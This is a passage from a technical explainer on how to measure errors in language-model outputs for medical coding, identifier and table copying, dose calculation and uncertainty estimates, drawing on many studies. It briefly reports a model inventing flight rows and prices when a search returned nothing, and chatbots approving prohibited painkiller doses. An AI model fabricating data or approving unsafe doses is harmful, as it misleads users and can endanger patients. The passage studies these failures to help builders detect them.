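Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, showed 27 images of patients with rare diseases to GPT-4o and asked for the most obvious ontology terms in each, with their identifiers. They looked up all 117 terms it gave. They found that 67 had the wrong identifier, and they could not find 40 of the terms on the ontology's website.

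The paper does not give the overlap between the 67 and the 40, but its results for a smaller model show that such counts do overlap. Llama 3.2 11B gave 63 terms, of which 62 had wrong identifiers and 26 were made up. Those counts add up to 88, so at least 25 terms must have had both faults. This makes sense, because a made-up term has no right identifier. If all 40 of GPT-4o's made-up terms are among its 67 errors, its answers divide like this:

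- 50 real terms with the right identifier
- 27 real terms with the wrong identifier
- 40 made-up terms

An existence check on the terms would remove the 40 and pass 77, of which 27 (35%) would still be wrong. The share of right answers would rise from 43% to 65% without any answer being corrected. At least 27 errors would remain, because the check can remove at most 40 of the 67.

That calculation assumes the check looks at the term's name. Many pipelines would keep only the identifier, and Zhong and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong identifiers belong to some other term. If all of them do, a check on identifiers alone would catch none of the 67.

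Zhong and colleagues consider the mismatched identifiers fairly harmless, because a diagnostic tool that receives the right name can ignore the number. This is reasonable for their own use, since GPT-4o's names were evidently useful even though most of its numbers were wrong. Ten junior doctors who saw GPT-4o's suggestions and then searched the official vocabulary themselves described 67% of the images correctly, against 20% for ten doctors who only searched. The suggestions could also mislead. GPT-4o missed the extra fingers or toes in one image, and only four of the ten doctors who saw its suggestions got that image right, against six of the ten who didn't. GPT-4o's output would be close to useless in a pipeline that passes on only the numbers.

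In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) set out to count the errors that language models make when asked for medical codes. They wrote that early evidence showed the models to be highly error-prone. Mount Sinai in New York, where several of the researchers work, cautioned that the task was artificial and that models could do worse in real use. A year later, Hou and colleagues reported that the published accuracy of language models at medical coding was below 50%.

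#### Training a model on the code list

Hou and colleagues suspected that the models hadn't learned the codes, so they trained several on all 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions in the American ICD-10. The share of codes that GPT-4o mini, a small model, got exactly right rose from 3% to 97%. But the test used the same official descriptions as the training, so this mostly shows that the model had memorized a table, and an ordinary lookup in that table would have scored 100%.

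The memorized table helped much less when the wording changed. GPT-4o mini's score fell to 84% on descriptions with typing errors and to 11% on descriptions that combined several conditions. The Llama models given the same training got almost no codes right on full hospital notes. One of them reached the 69% reported above only after further training on varied wording.

Hou and colleagues then examined 535 of the wrong codes from real notes:

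- 42% had no support in the note, such as a code for tobacco dependence when the note never mentioned smoking.
- 38% concerned a condition whose symptoms appeared in the note without the measurements needed to diagnose it.
- 12% broke a coding rule, for example by using two codes where the rules require a combined one.
- 8% came from misreading the context, such as coding a cancer that the patient no longer had.

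Under the four origins of a value, these are mostly errors of judgement: the model produced a real code for something that the note did not establish. Better recall of codes would not prevent these errors, and checking that a code exists would not detect them.

### Codes chosen from a list

A pipeline can avoid relying on the model's recall by searching the code list first and letting the model choose from the results. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 33 models, mostly from early 2025. The test used the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), a system of about 1,300 codes for family doctors, and 437 phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that users had typed into an ICPC-2 search engine. For each phrase, the model received 10 to 200 search results and had to return one code, or an empty answer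 if nothing fitted.

The benchmark reports an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct codes, FP is the number of incorrect codes, and FN is the number of blanks where the search results contained a correct code.

GPT-4o scored 0.43 from memory and roughly 0.70 to 0.74 with search results in the prompt. A program that always took the first search result scored 0.80, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.87. Most of the gain over unaided recall therefore came from the search engine, and a good model added a few points.

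Invented codes nearly vanished for most models. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues suggest that the search results in the prompt may be the reason, though they did not test this. This is plausible, since most models chose only from the codes they were given. But most possible ICPC-2 codes are also real. Each code is one of 17 letters followed by two digits, and about three quarters of the 1,700 combinations are in use, so even a model guessing at random among them would invent a code only about a quarter of the time.

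The models were much worse at declining to answer. They seldom returned an empty answer, and some chose a code even for unintelligible text. The wrong codes break down as follows:

| Situation | Share of wrong codes |
|---|---|
| A right code was in the search results, but the model chose another | 49% |
| The phrase was too vague for any code | 35% |
| A right code existed, but the search had missed it | 16% |

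The model should have left the answer empty in 51% of these cases. Almost all the errors were real but wrong codes, which are the dangerous kind. Giving the models a list did not make them much better at recognizing when nothing on it was suitable.

Like most benchmarks, this one does little to encourage models to leave an answer blank. When the search results contain a right code, F1 penalizes a blank answer and a wrong code equally. In a medical record, a wrong diagnosis is usually worse than a missing one. A builder who agrees should report the five classes separately, or at least penalize wrong codes more than blanks.

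The benchmark can also give full credit for false precision. ICPC-2 has separate codes for chest pain from the heart, from the muscles or bones, and from the lungs, plus one for unspecified chest pain. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues count all four as relevant to the phrase "chest pain" because the phrase came without a patient's notes. A model that picked the heart code would get full credit even though the phrase doesn't give a cause.

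Bai and colleagues tested a newer model on 500 whole clinical notes in English that people had already coded. The prompt included the American ICD-10 codes for heart and breathing symptoms, R00 to R09. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored an F1 of 0.87 and Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.69. Both found a similar share of the symptoms (84% and 83%), but 41% of the codes that Llama assigned were wrong, against 10% for gpt-oss. These results are weak evidence of recall across all 74,000 codes, because the test covered only a small part of ICD-10 and scored only the category. Both models are also more than a year behind the best of late 2026, which would probably do better.

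Many of the 500 notes contained no heart or breathing symptoms. At first, Bai and colleagues counted a note as a perfect match if neither the model nor the human coders had assigned it a code. They then added a stricter score that excludes such notes, because these easy matches could inflate the average. An evaluation should count correct blanks separately so that they don't hide errors on notes that need codes.

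### When the answer key is wrong

Human coders make mistakes too. In *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues (2025) found a German doctor's letter that gave C83.3 for a lymphoma that should have been coded C82.2. Both are real lymphoma codes. When four people independently coded the tumours in the same set of letters, their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two people who coded the notes for Bai and colleagues reached 0.75 on a similar scale.

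If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and a model that repeats the key's mistakes will score higher. The remedy is to review disagreements between the models and the key by hand, starting with those where several models give the same "wrong" answer. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues found a mistake in their key by reading DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For the phrase "uso de droga" (drug use), its reasoning compared a code for recreational use with one for substance abuse, but the key accepted only one of them.

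Record numbers are usually easy to check, because an account number either matches the one in the letter it was copied from or doesn't. The letter itself may contain a mistake, though.

### How a model copies an identifier

Account numbers, incident numbers and order numbers should nearly always be copied, because a model has no sensible way to recall or judge them. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could copy a string. It could keep track of position, so that it writes the eighth character by finding the eighth character of the original. Alternatively, it could match the local context by looking in the original for the last few characters it has written and writing whatever comes next there.

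Matching works well when the characters don't repeat. Suppose the original is 7341902856 and the model has just written 419. These three digits occur once in the original, followed by 0, so the next digit is 0. Now take 5500550055007. The sequence 5500 occurs three times, followed twice by 5 and once by 7. A model that relies on matching can't tell whether to continue the pattern or finish it. It may finish too early or go round again. (Real models work on tokens rather than single digits, but the same difficulty arises.)

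Wen and colleagues conclude that models mix the two methods. In a small model that they trained to copy, some parts of the network attended to the markers at the start and end of the string, which helps track position. Other parts matched similar stretches of text. When the model made a mistake, its last layer attended to the right place but also, at regular intervals, to wrong places nearby. They also proved that a two-layer network can copy by position over a wide range of lengths. The design of current models therefore doesn't rule out exact copying, but training seems to favour the shortcut of matching similar text.

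Experiments on large models fit this account. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters. The strings were random letters, long blocks of the same letter, or a single letter throughout, and each model made 50 attempts at each kind of string at each of five lengths. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on the repetitive strings they often stopped early or ran on. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. It also returned nothing in 69 of its 250 attempts at single-letter strings, but never did so with random ones.

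Wen and colleagues varied the amount of repetition in a string. They repeated a short block of two symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some of the symbols at random. The models copied the string correctly less often when more repeats of the block were left intact.

#### Can models copy account numbers?

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that language models can be trusted to copy random account numbers. Account numbers are usually far shorter than the strings in those experiments, and random characters are the easy case because almost every short stretch is unique. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the same leading models failed on many strings of 0s and 1s, but those strings were at least 128 symbols long, and the researchers chose them for their repetition. The common claim that models can't be trusted to copy account numbers may come partly from confusing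 copying with recall, since a model asked for an account number that isn't in its input will produce a wrong one.

"Almost flawlessly" may still not be good enough for a bank. If a test of n cases shows no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Suppose that a model copied all 50 of the 3,000-letter random strings correctly. Those 150,000 correct letters would suggest an error rate below 1 in 50,000 letters, or about 1 in 4,000 for a twelve-character account number. A pipeline that copied 100,000 account numbers a day could still get about 24 wrong. The estimate also assumes that errors are independent and that the model copies digits as accurately as letters, which Guo and colleagues did not test. A builder who needs a firmer figure can run a few thousand real account numbers through the live prompt, which takes little work because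 a script can check the answers.

The test set should include zero-padded identifiers and identifiers that closely resemble each other. Some organisations pad their numbers with zeros, as in 000000412000, and this kind of repetition causes errors in longer strings. Similar identifiers may cause more errors. If a document lists incidents 2026-118402 and 2026-118407, and a model has written 2026-1184, those digits match two places in the document with different endings. Neither paper tested lists of similar identifiers, so this is a prediction from the mechanism.

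Language models are already known to have trouble with long lists of readings. Wen and colleagues gave models 200 to 500 data points from simulated experiments, many of them regular waves, and asked them to return the same numbers as a Python list. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the lists. Across the two kinds of task, accuracy fell as the input got longer, often to well below 50%.

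### Rewriting whole tables

Pipelines often ask a model to copy a whole table. For example, an agent (a model that can call other programs) might search for flights and write out the results for the user or the next program. Hoang measured what is lost in this copying in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The test used 50 queries from a working travel agent, with saved results from real flight searches, under four conditions. In three, the model rewrote the results as a formatted table, as JSON (a common data format) or through a schema that constrained its output. In the fourth, the program sent the results directly to the user's screen.

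All three rewritten versions had errors in 11% to 13% of their cells, including wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. The schema made no noticeable difference to the average, as one would expect, since it guarantees only the form of the output. The direct route was 100% accurate because nothing in it could alter the data. The 11% to 13% figure doesn't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, so a shortened airline name may count as much as a wrong departure time. A builder should report errors in identifiers separately from errors in fields like these.

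Table size mattered a great deal. In *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the same flight lists and asked for only the afternoon departures. Hoang counted an answer as correct if it had the right number of rows and every field matched.

| Rows supplied | Model rewrites the table | Program filters and delivers the rows |
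|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

This task is harder than pure copying because the model also had to pick out the right rows, so some failures are selection errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, handled longer tables. On one of the routes, it made no mistakes up to 25 rows and was right 67% of the time at 100. Today's best models would presumably do better still. Hoang works for the company that runs the travel agent and already uses the direct route, but the difference is too large to be explained by a favorable choice of test.

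Someone checking individual cells would miss most of the failures. Hoang examined 99 failed answers in a related set of tests and found that in 96 of them practically every field shown was accurate, but rows were missing or didn't belong. In one case the right answer had 74 rows and the model gave 55. When the user then asked for the afternoon flights, the model worked from its own shortened list and returned 45 rows instead of 11.

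A table can have the right number of rows and still contain the wrong ones, so counting rows can miss identifier errors. Hoang's own scoring had this flaw, though correcting it changed the results very little. A safer method is to compare the set of identifiers in the source with the set in the output, and to report how many are missing, how many are extra and how many have changed.

Changed identifiers were less common than missing rows, appearing in 25 answers, or 2% to 3% of those with data (the paper gives two different totals for answers with data). In one answer, a flight number ending in BR62 became BR68. Another answer altered 24 of its 103 rows. These errors look like the mix-ups between similar identifiers that context matching would produce, although Hoang did not test that explanation. A flight number with one wrong digit may well belong to another real flight, which would put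 the error in the existing-but-wrong class.

A model can also invent a value it was supposed to copy if the source is missing. In one run with an early version of the prompt, the flight search failed to start, so the model had no results to copy. When the user asked for flights costing less than 10,800 points, the model made up two, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500, and went on filtering them for five more turns. Its output fitted the schema throughout. Hoang later fixed the prompt, which had encouraged such inventions, but the model still made up a row or two in some runs where the search returned nothing. A test of copying should therefore include cases with an empty source, and count any identifier in the output for those cases as an error.

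## Measuring errors in doses and other quantities with units

Dose errors can be measured by size, like coordinate errors, but moving the decimal point one place changes a dose tenfold. A model filling in a dose field may have to recall a recommended dose, extract a dose from a note, calculate one from weight or kidney function, or convert it to another unit or a volume of liquid. These steps fail at different rates and for different reasons, so a builder should test each separately.

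### A worked dose

Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and the recommended dose of a medicine is 15 mg per kg. The child needs 12 × 15 = 180 mg. The medicine is a liquid with 120 mg in every 5 mL, or 24 mg per mL, so the right volume is 180 ÷ 24 = 7.5 mL. A model could get this wrong in several ways:

| Mistake | Volume written | What the child gets | Multiple of the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 mL | 180 mg | 1 |
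| Surplus digit | 7.53 mL | 180.7 mg | 1.004 |
| Decimal slip | 75 mL | 1,800 mg | 10 |
| Micrograms in place of milligrams | 0.0075 mL | 0.18 mg | 0.001 |
| Wrong concentration (250 mg per 5 mL) | 3.6 mL | 86.4 mg | 0.48 |

The last three answers look as exact as the right one because all four have two significant digits. A decimal slip or a switch from milligrams to micrograms moves the decimal point but doesn't change the digits. With the wrong concentration, the model does the division correctly but uses the wrong number. The surplus digit is the only mistake that changes how precise the answer looks, and it is harmless because a weight of 12.05 kg would produce 7.53 mL, and an ordinary oral syringe can't measure the extra 0.03 mL.

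A parent would probably hesitate to give a toddler 75 mL (15 teaspoons), but a program accepts that dose unless someone has set a limit. Even a limit might not catch the 3.6 mL dose, because that is the right volume for a baby of just under 6 kg.

Percentages are a poor way to report these errors. A tenfold overdose is an error of +900% and a tenfold underdose is −90%, although the same slip causes both. A ratio treats them equally:

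fold error = the larger of (written ÷ right) and (right ÷ written)

A builder can report the share of doses within a small tolerance of the correct dose and the share that are off by a factor of two or more, counting overdoses and underdoses separately because they do different harm.

To test one step, the builder supplies the other information the model needs. A conversion test, for example, gives the model the 180 mg dose and the label on the bottle. The scoring script should convert units before it compares answers, so that 0.18 g counts as 180 mg, and should reject a number without a unit. The question must also specify whether it wants a single dose or a daily total, because 180 mg and 720 mg could both be correct for a child who takes four doses a day.

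### Recalling a recommended dose

Doses are hard to recall when they depend on the patient's condition. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney injury: a young woman, an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis and a two-year-old girl on unusually intensive dialysis. Six researchers put each question to each chatbot between July and September 2025. They compared the answers with doses they had agreed on beforehand from the research literature. Agreement averaged 63% and ranged from 28% for Google Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that cited real papers every time.

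Individual chatbots were also inconsistent. When one researcher asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the highest daily dose was on average almost six times the lowest. Across all six chatbots, the largest gap was about elevenfold. All 18 of Claude's answers acknowledged uncertainty, but none of ChatGPT's did.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference. Claude's answers matched the researchers' consensus 69% of the time, but matched Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, only 28% of the time. In cases this difficult, the recommended dose is partly a matter of judgement, so testers should name the reference they treat as correct.

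*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots' knowledge of children's doses indirectly, by asking whether each of 60 cases written for the study contained an error. Half the cases had a wrong dose, frequency or drug. GPT-5 found 27 of the 30 errors but also reported errors in 8 of the 30 correct cases. Its accuracy was 82% in English and 75% in Arabic.

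Models also struggle to apply the dose limits for common painkillers to what somebody has already taken. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, mostly from Reddit. The correct answer to each was yes, no or "not enough information". The models scored between 45% and 62%, while always answering no would have scored 50%. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because it checked the 4,000 mg daily limit but not the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

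Accuracy is a poor measure of how dangerous the models' mistakes are. The models approved between 14% and 60% of the prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra, the newest, scored only 55% overall but approved just 15% of prohibited doses. Most of its other errors on questions about prohibited doses were claims that information was missing, which are annoying but much safer. Supplying the facts from the product labels raised accuracy, but it could also make models overlook information that really was missing.

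### Extracting a dose from a note

Models now extract values from clean text about as well as people. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model with a human annotator on 40 invented letters about cancer patients, each containing 14 values. The model extracted 99.5% to 99.8% of the 560 values correctly, making one to three mistakes, while the human extracted 98.0% correctly, making about 11.

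Real notes are messier, and so are the records researchers compare them with. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (2026), a model filled in forms from radiotherapy notes. 84% of its entries matched the hospital's routine data, and it gave a conflicting value in 8.6% of the test cases. But a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine entries were wrong.

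Both tests covered clinical details in general. Doses are probably harder than most, because a single note may contain the old dose, the new dose and the daily total, all in milligrams. A test set should include such notes and score the number, unit, frequency and route (e.g. by mouth or by injection) separately.

### Calculating a dose

Good models were already reliable by mid-2024 when the question gave the dose per kilogram and the patient's weight. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (Levin, Orkaby and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 children's nurses and three models on nine calculations. One question asked how many millilitres to give a 10 kg child who needs 10 mg per kg from a liquid with 1.25 g in 5 mL, which is 0.4 mL. The nurses averaged 93%, and 83% of them got the hardest question right. GPT-4o and Claude answered all nine correctly. Llama 3 8B, a small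 open model, missed three, and its wrong doses were all too low.

Nine questions are far too few to show that a model is safe, since a model that errs more than a quarter of the time could still answer all nine correctly. GPT-4o got a perfect score on them but only 77% in English on the cases by Abu-Farha and colleagues, which required knowledge of the recommended doses.

For drugs that the kidneys remove, the calculation often starts with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. It estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine, a waste product, each minute:

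clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4. His clearance is 53 × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4); for a woman, the result would be multiplied by 0.85. The official answer is 25.2381, which has six digits even though the creatinine measurement has only two.

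The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from radiotherapy, where the dose is an amount of radiation. Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, gave 12 models 300 or 600 calculations each, without tools. A program computed the correct answers from published protocols, and the tolerance was between 0.5% and 2%. GPT-6 Astra got every answer right, and three other models (Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol) scored between 99.3% and 99.7%. The weakest model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 33%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 90%, mainly because its provider blocked some responses and others stopped early, but 98.5% of its completed answers were right.

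Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 93.7% overall, but it made the same mistake in 19 of 20 calculations of one type. These calculations set how much radiation the machine should deliver when the tumour is 100 cm from the source and staff calibrated the beam at a point slightly further away. Radiation weakens with the square of distance, so the calculation needs a correction of ((100 + d) ÷ 100)², where d is the extra distance in centimetres. Sonnet left the correction out, which raised the machine setting by 3.0% to 6.5%. At a higher reasoning setting, it still omitted the correction in 14 of 20 calculations.

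A test with a loose tolerance would miss many errors like these, since 21 of Sonnet's 38 wrong answers were within 5% of the right one. Even a tight tolerance can miss errors that cancel out. GPT-6 Luna passed 7 of the 20 hardest beam calibrations, but 4 of those 7 answers contained one error that lowered the dose and another that raised it by a similar amount.

### Decimal slips and conversions

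The best models rarely make decimal slips, but the slips they do make are large. The top four models in *MedPhysBench* gave 2,100 answers between them, and only five contained real errors. Three of the five were tenfold slips:

| Right answer (gray) | Model's answer (gray) |
|---|---|
| 0.7499 | 0.07499 |
| 0.6828 | 6.828 |
| 1.332 | 13.32 |

The gray is the unit of absorbed radiation. Each wrong answer has the same four digits as the right one, as in the worked dose. The overall error rate was one in 700 answers, but all three errors came from the 70 answers to one type of question, a calculation of about six steps. A builder whose pipeline repeats one type of calculation thousands of times should therefore measure the error rate for that calculation, since an average over many types could greatly understate it.

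Hambrick and colleagues found another tenfold error. Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day for the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg, and stated that this was 13 to 17 mg per kg per hour, when it is 1.3 to 1.7. The daily dose was also too low, at most half of what the researchers recommended.

Some conversion errors are harder to recognise because the factor isn't a power of ten. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. The 87-year-old's result would be 124 in those units instead of 1.4. A model that puts 124 into the formula gets a clearance of 0.28 instead of 25.24, so the digits change as well as the decimal place.

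Converting a dose of one drug into an equivalent dose of another also requires knowing their relative strengths. Zhong, Luo and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5.5 writes small calculator programs and a smaller model extracts the inputs. One program had to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. It checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone" before checking for "hydrocortisone", so it matched the wrong drug and used that drug's strength. It returned 4.89 mg instead of the official answer of 6.029 mg, a 19% error that would be hard to spot by eye.

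The official answer, 6.029 mg, is also falsely precise, since it gives four digits and the second is wrong. By the usual equivalence, 20 mg of hydrocortisone matches 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, a factor of 0.0375, which gives 6.11 mg. The official figure seems to come from rounding the factor to 0.037 first.

### Errors of formula, input and arithmetic

The steroid case comes from MedCalc-Bench, the best-known benchmark for medical calculation. It gives a model a patient's note and asks for one of 55 common scores or values, including some doses. For scores that come from an equation, answers within 5% count as correct. The first version appeared in 2024, and the corrected version, MedCalc-Bench Verified, has 1,100 test cases. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, and Zhong, Luo and colleagues report these scores on it:

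| Method | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Question and note only | DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.8% |
| Formula in the prompt | GLM-4.6V | 81.5% |
| Formula in the prompt | GLM-4.7 (275 cases) | 85.5% |
| Model can run Python code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2% |
| Calculator programs and a separate extractor | GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-8B | 86.7% |

The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank the methods. Today's best models would probably score higher. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2 the cases that GLM-4.6V had failed and estimated that the highest achievable score is 94.7% to 97.4%, partly because some of the official answers are wrong.

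Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 faults in the benchmark's calculators. One calculator used a factor of 0.13 to convert fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine, while current American guidance gives 2.4, about 18 times as much. In another, a misspelled field name removed the points for liver disease from every patient's score. An answer key generated by a program can therefore contain the same kinds of errors it is used to detect.

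A single score doesn't show which step failed. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) removed faulty cases from the original benchmark and graded the formula, inputs, arithmetic and final answer separately. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 62.7% to 43.6% when every step had to be right and the tolerance was stricter. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the grader was a language model, which agreed with medical experts on 78% of judgements about inputs and 98% of those about final answers.

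Wang and colleagues also counted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made on 940 cases. They then supplied the formulas and had the model write code to do the arithmetic. An answer could contain several errors:

| Kind of error | Model alone | With formulas and code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 170 | −78% |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 74 | −83% |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 83 | −59% |
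| Wrong input value | 301 | 237 | −21% |

Judging by the leading models' results in *MedPhysBench*, formula and arithmetic errors have also become less common in newer models working without tools. Cheaper models still make formula errors, as Sonnet's missing correction shows. The best models rarely make arithmetic errors, but those they do make can be tenfold. The comparison across years is rough because the benchmarks differ and *MedPhysBench* states most of the inputs directly, so it barely tests extraction.

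Wrong inputs seem to be the most persistent problem. In the system built by Zhong, Luo and colleagues, the extractor got 97.5% of individual inputs right, but a calculation needs about six inputs on average, and one wrong input can make the result wrong. Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a wrong input, and the other 66 came from the calculator programs or from rules about rounding, dates and format. Some of the inputs it got wrong required judgement to extract. For example, the extractor did not infer that a patient taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, presumably had high cholesterol.

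### Calculating the thickness of a wall

Unstated assumptions can matter more than arithmetic. In an engineering problem from *MedPhysBench*, models had to calculate how many centimetres thick the walls of a radiotherapy room must be to protect the people outside. One input was the share of the time that the beam points in a given direction. The questions didn't state this share for radiation that scatters off the patient, and the answer key assumed the cautious value of 1.

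On one question, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon both used a quarter, as worked examples in the official guidance do, and got walls about 13% thinner than the answer key's. Nusrat found that, at the angle in that question, the choice between 1 and a quarter changes the thickness by 5% to 28%. Either value can be right, depending on how the hospital uses the machine. Without that information, a thickness given to the nearest millimetre would be falsely precise.

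### A system in use at a pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy has tested a language model on real prescriptions. The pharmacy's staff must turn doctors' directions, which may be confusing or inconsistent, into clear instructions for patients. Bayati, who developed the model with collaborators at Amazon, says that errors in directions are the most common kind (Stanford University, 2025).

The system, MEDIC, uses its language model only to extract the main parts of a direction, such as the dose and the frequency. Ordinary program rules then assemble these parts into a sentence and stop if something looks unsafe. The developers trained the model on 1,000 directions annotated by experts, then compared MEDIC with two alternatives on 1,200 prescriptions. They counted near misses, which are errors that staff catch before the medicine reaches the patient. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions produced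 1.5 times as many near misses as MEDIC, and leading general-purpose models of the time produced 4.4 times as many. The careful annotation and the rules evidently mattered more than the amount of training data.

During a trial in the live pharmacy, MEDIC reduced near misses by 33% (confidence interval 26% to 40%). This is encouraging, but near misses would also fall if staff trusted the directions more and caught fewer errors. *Using AI to improve medication safety* (Westbrook, Wabe and Raban, 2024), a commentary, argues that reducing medication errors for patients will take more than clearer directions. Amazon says a pharmacist still reviews every prescription, so the trial doesn't show how safe the directions would be without that review.

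## Getting a usable statement of uncertainty from the model

Amazon's pharmacists review every prescription, so they can catch a bad direction whether or not the model was sure of it. A pipeline without such a review needs another way to tell which values to doubt. A test that finds 10% of diagnosis codes wrong doesn't show which codes in tomorrow's batch will be wrong, so a builder needs a statement of uncertainty for each value. That statement usually has to come from the model that wrote the value.

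### Four methods and what they need

| Method | What it needs | Model calls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an interval | Text output | One | Intervals are usually much too narrow |
| Ask for a probability of being right | Text output | One | Usually too high on hard questions |
| Read token probabilities | A provider that reveals them | One | They depend on wording as well as fact |
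| Sample repeatedly | Text output | Several | Misses errors that the samples share |

For a quantity such as a dose, the builder can ask the model for an interval, with a lower and an upper bound, that has, say, a 90% chance of containing the true value. For a point on a map, a radius around the point is simpler. The builder then checks the coverage, which is the share of test cases in which the interval or circle contains the true value.

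A pipeline can ask the model how likely an identifier or a quantity is to be right, but for a quantity the question has to include a tolerance, such as "How likely is this point to be within 1 km of the true location?" Without a tolerance, the probability is close to zero, because a coordinate like 44.318207 is very unlikely to be exactly right.

Token probabilities, which the model uses to pick each piece of text, are hard to interpret for coordinates. The values 44.318207 and 44.318208 are 11 centimetres apart but count as different strings, so a model that has the location right to within ten metres may still give each string a low probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into another problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. If a model's written reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the next C is almost certain however doubtful the reasoning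 was. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) adds that the link between token probabilities and correctness can change with the prompt or the model version, so a builder would have to measure it again after every update.

Sampling means asking the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. For codes, a script can remove formatting differences and then count how often each code appears. For free text, researchers first group the answers by meaning, a method called semantic entropy.

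Agreement between samples shows only that the scatter is small, as with Gemini's tight cluster about 300 metres from St Anne's Column. Subtracting one answer from another cancels any error they share, so no number of samples will reveal it. Identifiers have the same problem, since a model that learned a hospital's old ID will repeat it every time. Adding more agents doesn't help much if they all run on the same model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that such agents may reproduce the same error.

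Disagreement is much better evidence. If five samples give five different account numbers, at least four are wrong.

### Stated intervals are too narrow

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test made from Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), so the models only had to get the scale right. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer about 65% of the time.

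Asking for more certainty made little difference. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Coverage requested | Stated interval | Interval built from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, Epstein and colleagues asked the model for a single whole number and read off the probabilities of the alternatives, which avoids many nearly identical strings. They could do this only for GPT-4o-mini because the other models' providers revealed too few probabilities.

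Coverage alone is a poor target, since an interval from zero to infinity always contains the truth. FermiEval therefore also uses the Winkler score, which penalizes both width and misses:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the truth

U and L are the upper and lower bounds, α is the permitted share of misses (0.1 for a 90% interval), and lower scores are better. By this measure, the token probabilities improved the 95% and 99% intervals but worsened the 90% intervals, because the extra width raised the score more than the reduction in miss penalties lowered it.

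Epstein and colleagues suggest that coverage stays near 65% because a model behaves as if each answer drew on a random slice of the plausible range that misses the extremes. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, even an interval that spans all of it will be right only 65% of the time. They prove that, if this theory is true, coverage can be corrected by asking for the interval many times and taking a low percentile of the lower bounds and a high percentile of the upper bounds. This would not help if the model's information about the whole range is wrong.

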